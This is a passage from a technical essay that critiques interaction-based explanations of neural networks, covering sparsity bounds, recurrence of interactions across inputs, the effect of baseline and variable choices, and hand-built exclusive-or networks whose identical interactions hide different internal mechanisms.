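The remaining step is from a sum of effects to the number of large ones. The three pair effects in the example are 0, −4 and 2. They sum to −2, but their absolute values sum to 6. The ratio of the two sums is the share of the effects that survives cancellation, here −1/3:

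$$\eta^{(k)}=\frac{A^{(k)}}{\sum_{|S|=k}|I(S)|}$$

Every salient interaction has an absolute effect of at least some threshold $\tau$, so the number of salient interactions of order $k$, written $R^{(k)}$, satisfies

$$R^{(k)}\le\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{|S|=k}|I(S)|=\frac{|A^{(k)}|}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|}$$

The paper on training dynamics summarizes the result as $O(n^\xi/\tau)$ salient AND interactions, which means that their number grows no faster than a constant times $n^\xi/\tau$. The exponent $\xi$ depends on how smooth the network's function is, and Ren and colleagues report that it is usually between 1.9 and 2.2. With an exponent of 2, going from ten to twenty variables would raise the limit about fourfold, while the number of possible sets would rise 1,024-fold. The limit is fairly loose at ten variables. Ren, Gao and colleagues counted about 51 salient interactions per sentence for the language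 model LLaMA-7B, compared with a calculated limit of 293 and 1,024 possible sets.

In the 2026 study, the limit is $M/(\eta\varepsilon)$, where $M$ is the smallest total of the absolute order sums, over AND and OR interactions, that fits the curve to within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues derive this expression, but their evidence that $M$ is small is numerical. They sampled 10,000 curves that meet the two criteria for each setting of $n$, $C$ and $\varepsilon$, and reported the 95th percentile of $M$. This shows that $M$ is small for most of the sampled curves, but does not guarantee it for every network that meets the criteria.

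Both limits depend on $\eta$, which can be tiny under either set of conditions, and the $O(n^\xi/\tau)$ summary omits it. For example, suppose that each of ten variables adds 0.1 to the output. Suppose also that each of the 252 sets of five variables has an AND effect, which is +1 for a random half of the sets and −1 for the other half. These effects sum to zero, so the average curve is still a straight line from 0 to 1, which is monotonic and smooth, even though the function has 252 large interactions.

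Trained networks don't seem to behave like this. Zhang and colleagues found that $\eta$ averaged 0.376 on language models and 0.247 on image networks, and exceeded 0.1 for most inputs to both. They acknowledge that they measured these values but did not derive their distribution. Measuring $\eta$ also requires computing the effects whose number the limit is supposed to explain. The theory therefore explains why the order sums are small, but relies on experiments to rule out large effects of opposite sign that cancel in those sums.

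Neither proof mentions layers, neurons or weights. Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute sparsity to tasks that require smooth inference on masked inputs, not to the architecture or to sparse parameters or hidden features. Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar patterns may emerge in other black-box systems, because the proof doesn't depend on any particular architecture.

This generality makes the theorems less useful as evidence about mechanism. A person scoring the masked sentences by hand could satisfy the same criteria, and so could two networks with completely different internal steps. If sparse interactions follow from how outputs respond to masking, we should expect to find them whether or not the network contains detectors for those combinations of variables.

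The theorems weaken the argument that it would be a strange coincidence for 50 numbers to reproduce 1,024 outputs if the network didn't work by detecting those 50 combinations. They provide most of another explanation for why so few numbers are enough, but they don't explain the limited cancellation. Some fact about the internals of trained networks may explain it, but establishing that would require looking at the internals.

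### Whether the same interactions recur

The third premise compares the tables of different inputs, so the algebra doesn't guarantee it. Ren, Gao and colleagues give an example from PointNet++. Across five motorbikes, the effect of the set {light, front wheel} was between 1.72 and 1.96, and the effect of {front wheel, mid frame, back frame} was between −1.23 and −0.84.

To measure recurrence more systematically, Zhang and colleagues built a dictionary of the 100 interactions that were most often salient for one class, then calculated what share of each input's salient interactions the dictionary contained. For a ResNet-50 trained to recognize eyeglasses, they used 50 faces from the CelebA dataset, each divided into nine parts, such as the nose, chin and hair. The dictionary covered 83.0% of the salient interactions. For PointNet, they used 100 motorbikes from the ShapeNet dataset, also with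 nine parts each, and the coverage was 68.7%.

Nine parts form 511 non-empty sets. Counting AND and OR separately, there are 1,022 possible interactions, so a random dictionary of 100 would cover about 10% of the salient ones. The recurrence is therefore real, but a random dictionary is a weak baseline. The nine single parts and 36 pairs have only 90 AND and OR interactions between them, which would all fit in a dictionary of 100. If most salient interactions involve one or two parts, such a dictionary would have high coverage for any kind of object. A stricter test would compare the observed dictionary with random ones that have the same mix of orders. The paper also appears to score the dictionary on the inputs used to build it, which raises coverage somewhat when there are only 50 faces.

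Li and Zhang had found similar coverage earlier, with dictionaries of 30 to 100 interactions. They also tested whether an interaction keeps the same sign. If it is salient with a positive effect on $m^+$ inputs of a class and with a negative effect on $m^-$ inputs, its discrimination power is

$$\beta=\frac{\max(m^+,m^-)}{m^++m^-}$$

This score ranges from 0.5, when an interaction's signs are evenly split across inputs, to 1, when they all agree. The average, weighted by how often each interaction is salient, was usually above 0.8. For comparison, an interaction with random signs on ten inputs would score about 0.62 on average.

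Their most convincing evidence comes from deliberately corrupted training data. Li and Zhang trained small networks to infer an indoor location from the strengths of wireless signals. They gave part of the training data random labels in some runs and added noise to the inputs in others. With significant noise of either kind, the dictionaries covered fewer of the salient interactions and the signs became less consistent, even though the effects still added up to the outputs. Recurrence and consistency therefore depend on what the network has learned. This answers much of Li and Zhang's own worry that interactions are just a mathematical transformation. But the corrupted data changed the network's function as well as whatever happens inside it, so we can't tell from this experiment which internal steps produce a recurring interaction.

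Ren, Gao and colleagues argue that recurrence follows from sparsity and matching. They reason that if each input had different salient interactions, the total number of patterns in the network would be explosively large. Neither property rules out such a total, though it may be implausible. Sparsity limits the number of salient interactions per input, and matching applies to one input at a time. Li and Zhang more cautiously present recurrence as an experimental finding and allow that there may be no theoretical proof of it.

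Recurrence also requires parts that correspond from one input to the next. In the CelebA experiment, noses can be compared across faces because people marked the nose in each image. The words in two ordinary prompts to a language model don't correspond in this way, and the group's language-model experiments compare different models on the same prompt.

### Two readings of the conclusion

On a weak reading, the conclusion describes the function the network computes. For a given input and masking method, a short list of AND and OR effects summarizes how the output depends on which variables are present, and parts of the list recur across inputs. The premises support this reading well for inputs with about ten variables.

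On a strong reading, the conclusion is that the network internally detects each combination in the list, and that the detected combinations then contribute their effects to the output. The premises don't establish this, because researchers compute every property in them from the network's outputs on masked inputs. Given the same fitting procedure, two networks with the same outputs on all the masked inputs have the same salient interactions, dictionaries and discrimination power, even if their internal steps differ. Adding more properties computed from these outputs therefore can't establish the conclusion either.

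Ren and colleagues claim only the weak reading in their more careful passages. They cite universal matching as their reason for saying that the entire function "equivalently" encodes an AND relationship. The theorem shows that we can rewrite the function's masked outputs with an AND term for that set of inputs, but not that any step of the network computes the term.

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as a projection of the network's true, or "oracle", inference patterns onto the space of interactions. A projection expresses something in terms chosen beforehand, as a flat map does with the Earth's surface. On this account, the network has its own inference patterns, possibly of various types, and the interactions are one way to represent them. This description is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the interactions themselves are the network's primitive patterns.

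The group objects that simple surrogate models can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns. This creates a similar tension, because Ren and colleagues call their own list of AND and OR effects a "surrogate logical model". They could reply that most surrogates lack the sparsity, recurrence and consistency of interactions. Those properties do make a surrogate better, but they all concern outputs, so the original objection still applies.

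Lou and colleagues come closer to the strong reading. They describe an interaction as a phrase pattern "automatically used by the LLM for inference", and present their study as a test of whether models share "internal inference patterns". They also call interactions a "compact functional approximation" to the model's prediction, which fits their evidence better. Li and Zhang concede at the end of their paper that it is "still hard to say" that interactions are an essential explanation of a network, and Ren, Gao and colleagues end theirs by saying the same about an ultimate explanation.

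### Are interactions more fundamental than neurons?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that interactions transfer between inputs and between models, "whereas individual neurons do not exhibit similar transferability". From this they suggest that interactions may be a more fundamental aspect of a network's representations. This argument doesn't require interactions to match any internal part of the network.

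The experiments that follow the claim measure how often interactions recur across faces and motorbikes and how far pairs of language models share them, but they include no corresponding measurement for neurons. Li and Zhang had said earlier that we cannot directly align the intermediate features of different networks, but they did not test this either.

A straightforward test within one network would be to record which neurons are strongly active for each of the 50 faces, build a dictionary of those active most often, and calculate its coverage in the same way as for interactions. The result might favour either side, because some neurons may respond to nearly every face with eyeglasses and others to only a few.

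Comparing different networks is harder because interactions are easier to match than neurons. The set {nose, left eye} has the same name in every network because the name comes from the input, whereas the 37th neuron in a layer of one network has no special relationship to the 37th in another. Before asking whether neurons transfer, a researcher would have to match them by what they do, for example by how similarly they respond to a large set of inputs. Features and circuits would also be fairer objects of comparison than single neurons, which often respond to several kinds of feature.

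Even if interactions transferred between networks better than neurons in a fair comparison, that wouldn't show they are more fundamental. Training pushes networks with the same task toward similar outputs, and interactions depend only on outputs, so we should expect the networks' interactions to agree to some extent. Training doesn't push networks nearly as strongly to compute those outputs in the same way. Interactions might therefore transfer better because the networks give similar answers, even though they compute them differently.

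## How one network can yield several sets of interactions

A network's interactions also depend on how researchers compute them. Researchers choose the baseline values, which parts of the input count as variables, and which output number to explain, and each choice can change the masked-output table. They then choose how to divide the table between AND and OR interactions, which can change the list of effects even when the table stays the same.

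### The baseline value

Suppose a network multiplies two numbers, $v=x_1x_2$, and the input is (1, 1). Its AND interactions depend on the value that replaces a masked number:

| Baseline of both numbers | Constant | First number | Second number | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 |

Both rows add up to the correct output of 1. In the first row, the numbers have an effect only together. In the second, each number appears to lower the output by itself, and the pair's effect is four times as large as in the first row. For baselines $b_1$ and $b_2$, the pair's effect is $(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2)$ and the first number's effect is $(x_1-b_1)b_2$. The rows differ because replacing a number with 0 makes the product 0, while replacing it with −1 only flips the product's sign.

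In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) treat this as a sign that some baselines are wrong. Their example is a network that recognizes a bird's head from its forehead, eyes and beak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the complete head adds 10 to the score and that blurring the forehead leaves 4 of those points. The method then gives {forehead, eyes, beak} an effect of 6 and {eyes, beak} an effect of 4, although the network has no separate response to eyes and beak. Blacking out the regions could cause a different problem, because the patches may form a line that the network responds to.

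They also prove that if a function is a single product of terms $(x_j-\delta_j)$, the baselines $\delta_j$ give exactly one interaction, but using wrong values for $m$ of them can split it into as many as $2^m$ effects, including the constant.

Papers from Zhang's group use several baselines. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, replace masked patches of handwritten digits with zeros and masked words with the embedding of a special token. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, mask parts of images by setting each masked variable to its average over the dataset. They acknowledge that such baselines can introduce bias and point to learned baselines as the remedy.

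To compare the options, Ren and colleagues masked random parts of 20 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10. They added up the absolute interaction effects in the masked images, subtracted the amount found in white noise, and divided by the total for the original images. A lower ratio means masking removed more of the old interactions and created fewer new ones.

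| Masking method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean values | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Values likely given the unmasked parts | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baselines | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Mean baseline values did much better than zeros on digits but worse on photographs, so a baseline that works for one dataset may not work for another.

The learned baselines are those that leave the fewest salient interactions over many inputs. Counting every interaction would take too long, so training penalizes low-order effects instead. It does this because wrong baselines tend to break one high-order interaction into many low-order ones. Many inputs are needed because, with only one, the baseline could be set equal to the input itself, and then masking would change nothing and every interaction would disappear.

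On 100 synthetic functions, the procedure found the correct baseline for about 98% of the variables. On real networks, it reached similar baselines in all but a few dimensions whether it started from zeros or from mean values. This makes the choice repeatable and much less arbitrary. But for the synthetic functions, the baseline counted as correct was the one that gave the simplest set of interactions. The comparison in the table also favours learned baselines, because it scores them on something close to what they were trained to reduce. Neither test shows that a network processes the learned value as a missing input.

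### Masking features instead of pixels

Zhang and colleagues mask blocks of internal features at the fourth ReLU layer of the VGG-16 image classifier, replacing them with a fixed baseline vector. Each position in that layer depends on a patch of 14 by 14 pixels, so features near the edge of one block also contain information about pixels in the next block. The interactions describe how the rest of the network responds to these features.

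As a result, two networks that give the same output for every image can have different interactions. Suppose one network passes $x_1$ and $x_2$ on unchanged and multiplies them. Another adds 1 to each number, then subtracts it before multiplying. Both compute $x_1x_2$. If we mask internal features by setting them to 0, then on the input (1, 1) the first network has individual effects of 0 and 0 and an interaction of 1. In the second network, a feature of 0 corresponds to an input of −1, so the individual effects are −2 and −2 and the interaction is 4.

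These interactions therefore contain some information about internal representation that interactions computed by masking the input can't provide. But they are harder to compare between networks, because the same baseline vector can mean different things in different networks. Masking word embeddings raises a similar problem. An embedding has 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large, so Chen and colleagues use a separate baseline for each model.

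### Which variables and which output

An interaction's order also depends partly on how someone divides the input into variables. In the invented scores for "not very good", the three words had a third-order effect of −1. If we treat "very good" as one variable, it has an effect of 5, "not" has an effect of −1, and the two together have an effect of −5. With only two variables, there is no third-order interaction. The merged effects are sums of the old ones, since 5 is 0 + 3 + 2 and −5 is 0 − 4 − 1.

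Leaving a word unmasked throughout can change the interactions even more. If only "very" and "good" are variables and "not" always stays in place, the effect of "good" changes from +3 to −1. This is common in practice. For long sentences, Chen and colleagues choose ten meaningful word pieces at random and leave the others in place. They say that the interactions then explain only the logic among the selected variables.

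The choice of output score can also create interactions. Suppose a classifier has three possible answers, and the correct answer's logit is always 0. One word raises the logit of the first wrong answer from 0 to 2, and another word does the same for the second wrong answer. The correct answer's logit never changes, so explaining it yields no interactions. If we explain the correct answer's log odds instead, each word has an effect of −1.43 and their interaction is +0.87. Zhang and colleagues say either score can be used. Chen and colleagues use log odds for text and the logit for digits.

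These results can all be correct. How a phrase affects the score and how a word affects it when "not" is present are different questions about the same network, so it would be a mistake to treat the answer to either one as the network's only set of interactions.

### Several exact AND-OR descriptions

Once these choices have fixed the masked-output table, the AND-only effects have just one solution. Allowing OR interactions removes this uniqueness. For exclusive-or, we have already seen three exact descriptions:

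| Description | First bit | Second bit | AND of both | OR of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND only | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| OR only | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both types | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Infinitely many other descriptions give the same outputs. We can subtract any number $t$ from both single-bit effects and add it to both pair effects without changing any output. If one bit is present, the OR effect restores the lost $t$, and if both are present, the AND and OR effects together restore the lost $2t$. Starting from the AND-only description, $t=1$ gives the third row and $t=2$ gives the second. The sum of the effects' absolute values is smallest at $t=1$, so the group's sparsity rule selects the third row.

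That rule doesn't always give a single answer. Suppose the second bit alone produces an output of 2 instead of 1, so that the four outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 0. These two descriptions are both exact, and both have the smallest possible total, 4:

| Description | First bit | Second bit | AND of both | OR of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $t=1$ | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| $t=2$ | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

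In one set, the first bit has no effect of its own. In the other, the first bit lowers the output and the second has no effect of its own. Every value of $t$ between 1 and 2 ties with them. Such ties are usual for two variables. If the AND-only effects are $a_1$, $a_2$ and $p$, the total is $|a_1-t|+|a_2-t|+|p+t|+|t|$, which is flat between the middle two of $a_1$, $a_2$, $-p$ and 0. For exclusive-or, these middle values are equal, so there is no tie.

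Chen and colleagues found the same kind of instability in real networks. They took a BERT model trained to classify sentences by sentiment and ran the sparsity procedure twice on the same sentence, with different random starting values for the $\gamma_T$ that divide the output. They then compared the 100 largest AND effects and the 100 largest OR effects between the two runs.

| Model | Overlap of AND interactions | Overlap of OR interactions |
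| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

With ten variables, two random selections of 100 sets out of 1,024 would overlap by about 10%, so some of these results are barely better than chance. They may exaggerate the problem, since the top 100 probably includes many effects close to zero, whose ranking means little. But for at least one sentence, even the five largest interactions differ between runs.

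They attribute the differences to local minima with similar totals. That can't be quite right, because a sum of absolute values of linear expressions is convex, and all local minima of a convex function have the same value. Either the runs reached different minima with exactly the same total, or at least one run stopped before reaching a minimum. An exact solver could show which explanation is correct. Better optimization would help only if a run stopped early.

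Li and Zhang note that the procedure usually starts from zero rather than from random values. Starting from zero should make the results repeatable, but it gives no reason to prefer the resulting solution over others with the same total.

### Favouring interactions that two networks share

Chen and colleagues address the instability by extracting interactions from several networks at once. They argue that an interaction is more likely to be faithful if it appears in different networks trained for the same task. For networks numbered $i=1,\dots,m$, their objective is

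$$\min\ \sum_{S\subseteq N}\Bigl(\max_i|I_{\text{and}}^{(i)}(S)|+\max_i|I_{\text{or}}^{(i)}(S)|\Bigr)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{S\subseteq N}\Bigl(|I_{\text{and}}^{(i)}(S)|+|I_{\text{or}}^{(i)}(S)|\Bigr)$$

For each set, the first part counts only the largest effect that any of the networks assigns to it. Suppose one network has an effect of 2 on a set $P$, and a second can be described equally well by an effect of 2 on $P$ or on another set $Q$. The first part is 2 if $P$ is chosen for both networks and 4 if $Q$ is chosen for the second. The second part, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, is the ordinary sparsity penalty. Without it, the optimizer could reduce the largest effects by adding many smaller ones that don't increase the first part, because another network already has a larger effect on the same set.

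The method also assumes that well-trained networks divide their outputs between AND and OR in similar ways. It gives them a common set of $\gamma_T$ values and limits how far each network's own values can differ from that set.

For one sentence with ten variables, BERT-base and BERT-large shared 25 of their 50 largest interactions, compared with 16 when the sparsity rule was applied to each model separately. Overlap also increased for two language models predicting the next word, LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and for two image networks recognizing the digit 3. The resulting descriptions were slightly less sparse. Low-order interactions were more likely to be shared than high-order ones.

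Two random selections of 50 effects out of 2,048 would share about one, so even the 16 shared interactions suggest that the two BERT models respond to masking in similar ways. The increase from 16 to 25 is weaker evidence, because the models and their outputs stayed the same and we should expect more overlap from an objective that rewards it. A useful control would apply the new objective to a normally trained network and one trained on random labels, then measure their overlap.

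This matters for later results because Zhang and colleagues use the same method when they report that language models share interactions. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* uses it to compare a network with a pruned copy, on the grounds that sensitivity to the $\gamma_T$ "hurts the stability of the evaluation". In both cases, pairing a network with a different one can change its list of interactions, even though the network itself is unchanged.

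Treating shared interactions as the faithful ones is also a problem because agreement between networks is better evidence of what a task requires than of what a particular network does. If one image classifier has learned to rely on a watermark in its training photographs, other classifiers may not share the resulting interactions. Those interactions would still reveal something important about how that classifier reaches its answers, although Chen and colleagues suggest that unshared interactions may be signals without clear meaning.

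Researchers who mainly want comparable numbers could report AND-only effects, which need no $\gamma_T$ and are unique once the table is fixed. However, AND-only effects give a longer description. In the same study, they were less sparse than the effects from the joint method, and the networks shared fewer of them.

### Why the simplest description may not be the network's own

Zhang's group can reasonably answer that its methods leave much less freedom than these examples suggest. Learned baselines replace an arbitrary masking value with one chosen by a stated criterion. Noise terms stop small irregularities in the output from growing into large high-order effects. The sparsity rule excludes most of the exact AND-OR descriptions, and joint extraction can help choose among the rest.

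Even with these remedies, someone still has to choose the variables and the output score, and researchers often don't use learned baselines. In the procedure that Lou and colleagues describe for language models, the researcher supplies the baseline. Using noise terms also involves a judgment that patterns too small to exceed the tolerance aren't worth explaining, whether or not the network computes them.

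Even if every choice had a unique answer, the reason for choosing it would still be simplicity. Ren et al. and Chen et al. both appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Scientists usually use it to choose between theories that make different predictions about future observations. But two exact AND-OR descriptions of the same table predict the same output for every masked state, so further masking of those variables can't show which is right.

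The same network can also look more or less simple depending on the patterns we allow. Exclusive-or needs two effects in AND-OR terms but only one Fourier coefficient besides the constant. It would need only one effect and no constant if we added "exactly one of these is present" to the permitted patterns.

Nor does ordinary training push a network towards a short list of AND and OR effects. It rewards correct answers, and a network can reach them by a route that looks roundabout from the outside. For example, it could compute $x_1x_2$ as

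$$\frac{(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}$$

With a baseline of 0, the simplest description is a single AND interaction between the two numbers. But each square responds to either number alone, so neither square detects that both are present. The AND pattern appears only after the subtraction, which cancels the contributions of the individual numbers.

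## Different mechanisms with identical interactions

A network that multiplies two numbers by subtracting squares has the same interactions as one that multiplies them directly, because the two give the same output for every pair of numbers. Two networks have identical interactions for an input whenever they give the same output on each of its masked states, even if their outputs differ elsewhere.

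To state this exactly, let $v$ and $w$ be two networks with the same input, variables and baseline values. Then

$$I_v(S)=I_w(S)\ \text{ for all } S\subseteq N\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad v(x_T)=w(x_T)\ \text{ for all } T\subseteq N$$

This holds because we can compute the interactions from the table and recover the table from the interactions, whatever the networks' layers, weights or training.

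Two networks with identical tables also have identical AND-OR interactions if the fitting procedure is deterministic, meaning that it always returns the same list for the same table and settings. The settings can differ between networks because some studies derive the error tolerance from a network's average behavior over many inputs, so two networks that agree on one input but not on others could get different tolerances. Conversely, identical lists imply identical tables if each list reproduces its table exactly. If the lists reproduce the tables only to within a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, identical lists imply only that the two networks' outputs differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on each masked state.

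### Four networks for exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is simple enough that we can build several networks for it by hand and look inside them. The input is again (1, 1) and the baseline value of each bit is 0, so the required outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Each of these networks has one hidden layer of ReLU units:

$$\begin{aligned}
A&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)\\
B&=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)\\
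C&=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)\\
D&=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)
\end{aligned}$$

Network A adds the bits and then corrects the sum. Its unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is active only when both bits are 1, and its weight of −2 brings the sum down from 2 to 0.

In Network B, one hidden unit is active when only the first bit is present, and the other when only the second is present. No unit detects both bits together. On the complete input (1, 1), neither unit is active, so the output is 0.

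Network C keeps the unit for "first without second", doubles its weight, and subtracts $x_1-x_2$ from the result. It needs the other four units to pass $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged to the output, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)=x_2$. Network D starts at 1 and subtracts 1 when neither bit is present or when both are, with a different unit active in each case.

AND interactions are linear, so we can compute the effects of each unit's contribution separately and add them:

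| Network | Contribution to the output | Constant | First bit | Second bit | Pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | $-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| B | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| C | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
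| C | $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | $-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| D | $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Each network** | **Total** | **0** | **1** | **1** | **−2** |

All four networks have a pair effect of −2, but it comes from different units. In A, all of it comes from a unit that detects both bits, so the interaction corresponds to something in the network in the single-unit sense. In B, half comes from each of two units that are inactive when both bits are present. In D, half comes from a unit that contributes −1 when both bits are absent and is otherwise inactive. Restoring one bit switches this unit off and restoring the second then changes nothing, so the formula gives the unit a pair effect of −1.

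In A, but not in B, the interaction between the two bits corresponds to an internal step that detects both of them. A and B have the same list of interactions, so the list alone can't show whether an interaction corresponds to such a step. The AND relationship that Ren and colleagues infer from such an effect is a property of the whole function, so all four networks have it and it can't be used to tell them apart.

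If we allow OR interactions, the sparsest description of all four networks is an OR effect of +1 and an AND effect of −1. "At least one bit" equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, so the OR effect uses half the weight of A's unit for "both", and the AND effect uses the other half. That unit therefore accounts for the AND effect and part of the OR effect in this description, whereas it accounts for one whole interaction in the description without OR interactions.

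### How far the agreement extends

The four networks give the same outputs on the masked states of (1, 1), but some differ elsewhere. The next table gives the effects of the first bit, the second bit and the pair for three combinations of input and baseline.

| Input and baseline | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1), baseline 0 | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, −2 |
| (0.5, 0.5), baseline 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
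| (1, 1), baseline −1 | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, −4 | 2, 2, −4 | 2, 2, −2 |

A and B agree least. At (0.5, 0.5), A outputs 1 and B outputs 0, so the pair effect is 0 for A and −1 for B. Within the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, they agree at every point on the edges but nowhere inside. Their interactions are also identical for an input like (1, 0.3) with a baseline of 0, because all four of its masked states lie on the edges.

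A and D agree whenever $x_1+x_2$ is at least 0, so their interactions match for every input and baseline made of non-negative numbers. When the sum is negative, A outputs 0 and D outputs the sum, so a baseline of −1 reveals the difference.

B and C both compute $|x_1-x_2|$ for every pair of real numbers, with C using the identity $|t|=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)-t$. Every masked state is another input, so B and C have the same interactions for every choice of input and baseline. An intervention on a hidden unit can distinguish them. If we set the activation of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ to 0 on the input (1, 0), B's output drops from 1 to 0, while C's drops from 1 to −1.

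Logic also offers a way to explain the difference between A and B. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) translates ReLU networks into formulas of a logic whose truth values range from 0 to 1. (Yani Zhang is at ETH Zurich and isn't part of the Shanghai group.) In this logic, "$x$ and $y$" has the value $\max\{0,x+y-1\}$, "$x$ or $y$" has the value $\min\{1,x+y\}$, and "not $x$" has the value $1-x$. For inputs between 0 and 1, A computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$, and not both", while B computes "$x_1$ and not $x_2$, or $x_2$ and not $x_1$".

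These are the two usual textbook definitions of exclusive-or. They are equivalent in ordinary two-valued logic, which has the additional rule that "$x$ or $x$" equals $x$. This rule fails at $x=0.5$, where "$x$ or $x$" equals 1. Masking only sets a bit to 0 or 1, where the rule holds, so the two definitions give the same output.

### A lookup table as the limiting case

For any masked-output table at all, we can build one network with a detector for each interaction and another that simply stores the answers. Let $z_i$ be 1 if variable $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked. (If the variable is a number that differs from its baseline, the first layer can produce $z_i$ by shifting and rescaling it.) The two networks are

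$$f(z)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}I(S)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}z_i-|S|+1\Bigr)$$

$$g(z)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(x_S)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}z_i-\sum_{i\notin S}z_i-|S|+1\Bigr)$$

In $f$, the unit for $S$ outputs 1 whenever all the variables in $S$ are present, regardless of the others. Its weight is the interaction effect of $S$, so $f$ is universal matching implemented as a network. In $g$, the unit for $S$ outputs 1 only in the masked state where the variables in $S$ are present and all the others are absent. Its weight is the stored output for that state. Both networks reproduce the whole table, so they have identical interactions.

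For "sit down and take it easy", suppose as before that the score is 2 when "take it easy" is complete and 0 otherwise. The detector network $f$ needs only one unit, which is active whenever all three words are present. The lookup network $g$ needs eight units, one for each masked state that contains the phrase, because the 56 states with a score of 0 need none. The complete sentence activates only its own unit in $g$. If we mask "sit", that unit switches off and a different one switches on. No unit in $g$ stays on across all eight states, yet the method assigns an effect of 2 to {take, it, easy} in both networks.

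B turns out to be the lookup network for exclusive-or. Its two units correspond to the two rows of the table with non-zero outputs.

Ma and Kanai (2026) use the same contrast in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a paper on whether computation could give rise to consciousness. They point out that a system which only looks up stored answers can match a recurrent network's outputs on many inputs, despite having a very different internal organization. A lookup table is an extreme example, since it needs up to 1,024 entries for ten variables and is useless on any sentence it doesn't contain.

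Evidence that interactions recur across inputs doesn't rule out a lookup table. The recurrence experiment used 50 faces, each divided into nine parts, which gives 25,600 masked outputs. A table of those outputs would have the same salient interactions and dictionary coverage as the trained network. A lookup table is implausible because the network also works on new faces, but the interactions of those 50 faces don't measure this.

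### Are these examples contrived?

The weights of the four exclusive-or networks are suspiciously tidy. If the agreement between A and B depended on having exactly those weights, it would have little practical importance. But suppose training produces a network whose outputs are 0.01, 0.98, 1.03 and −0.02 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0. Both of these networks match all four numbers exactly:

$$\begin{aligned}
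A'&=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.97x_1+1.02x_2)-2.02\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+0.01\\
B'&=\mathrm{ReLU}(0.97x_1-x_2+0.03)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1.05x_2-1.05x_1)-0.02
\end{aligned}$$

$A'$ still has a unit that is active only when both bits are present, and both units in $B'$ are still inactive on (1, 1). We can make the same adjustment for any table close to the exclusive-or table.

There is also evidence from networks that are trained rather than designed by hand. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. It then tested every possible combination of removed neurons and connections, and found 85 different sub-networks that each computed exclusive-or perfectly on their own. The sub-networks had to give the right answers but not exactly the same scores, so their interactions need not be identical.

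They also listed 56 formulas for exclusive-or made from AND, OR and negation, with a nesting depth of at most three. They used interchange interventions to compare two candidate formulas with the trained network, and found 159 ways to map a formula's steps onto groups of neurons with perfect agreement. Both formulas had perfect mappings. These results make it hard to dismiss alternative mechanisms as artificial, but they also mean that looking inside a network won't automatically identify a single mechanism.

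*Same behavior, different mechanism* uses a general construction to prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with the same input-output law at any chosen response time.

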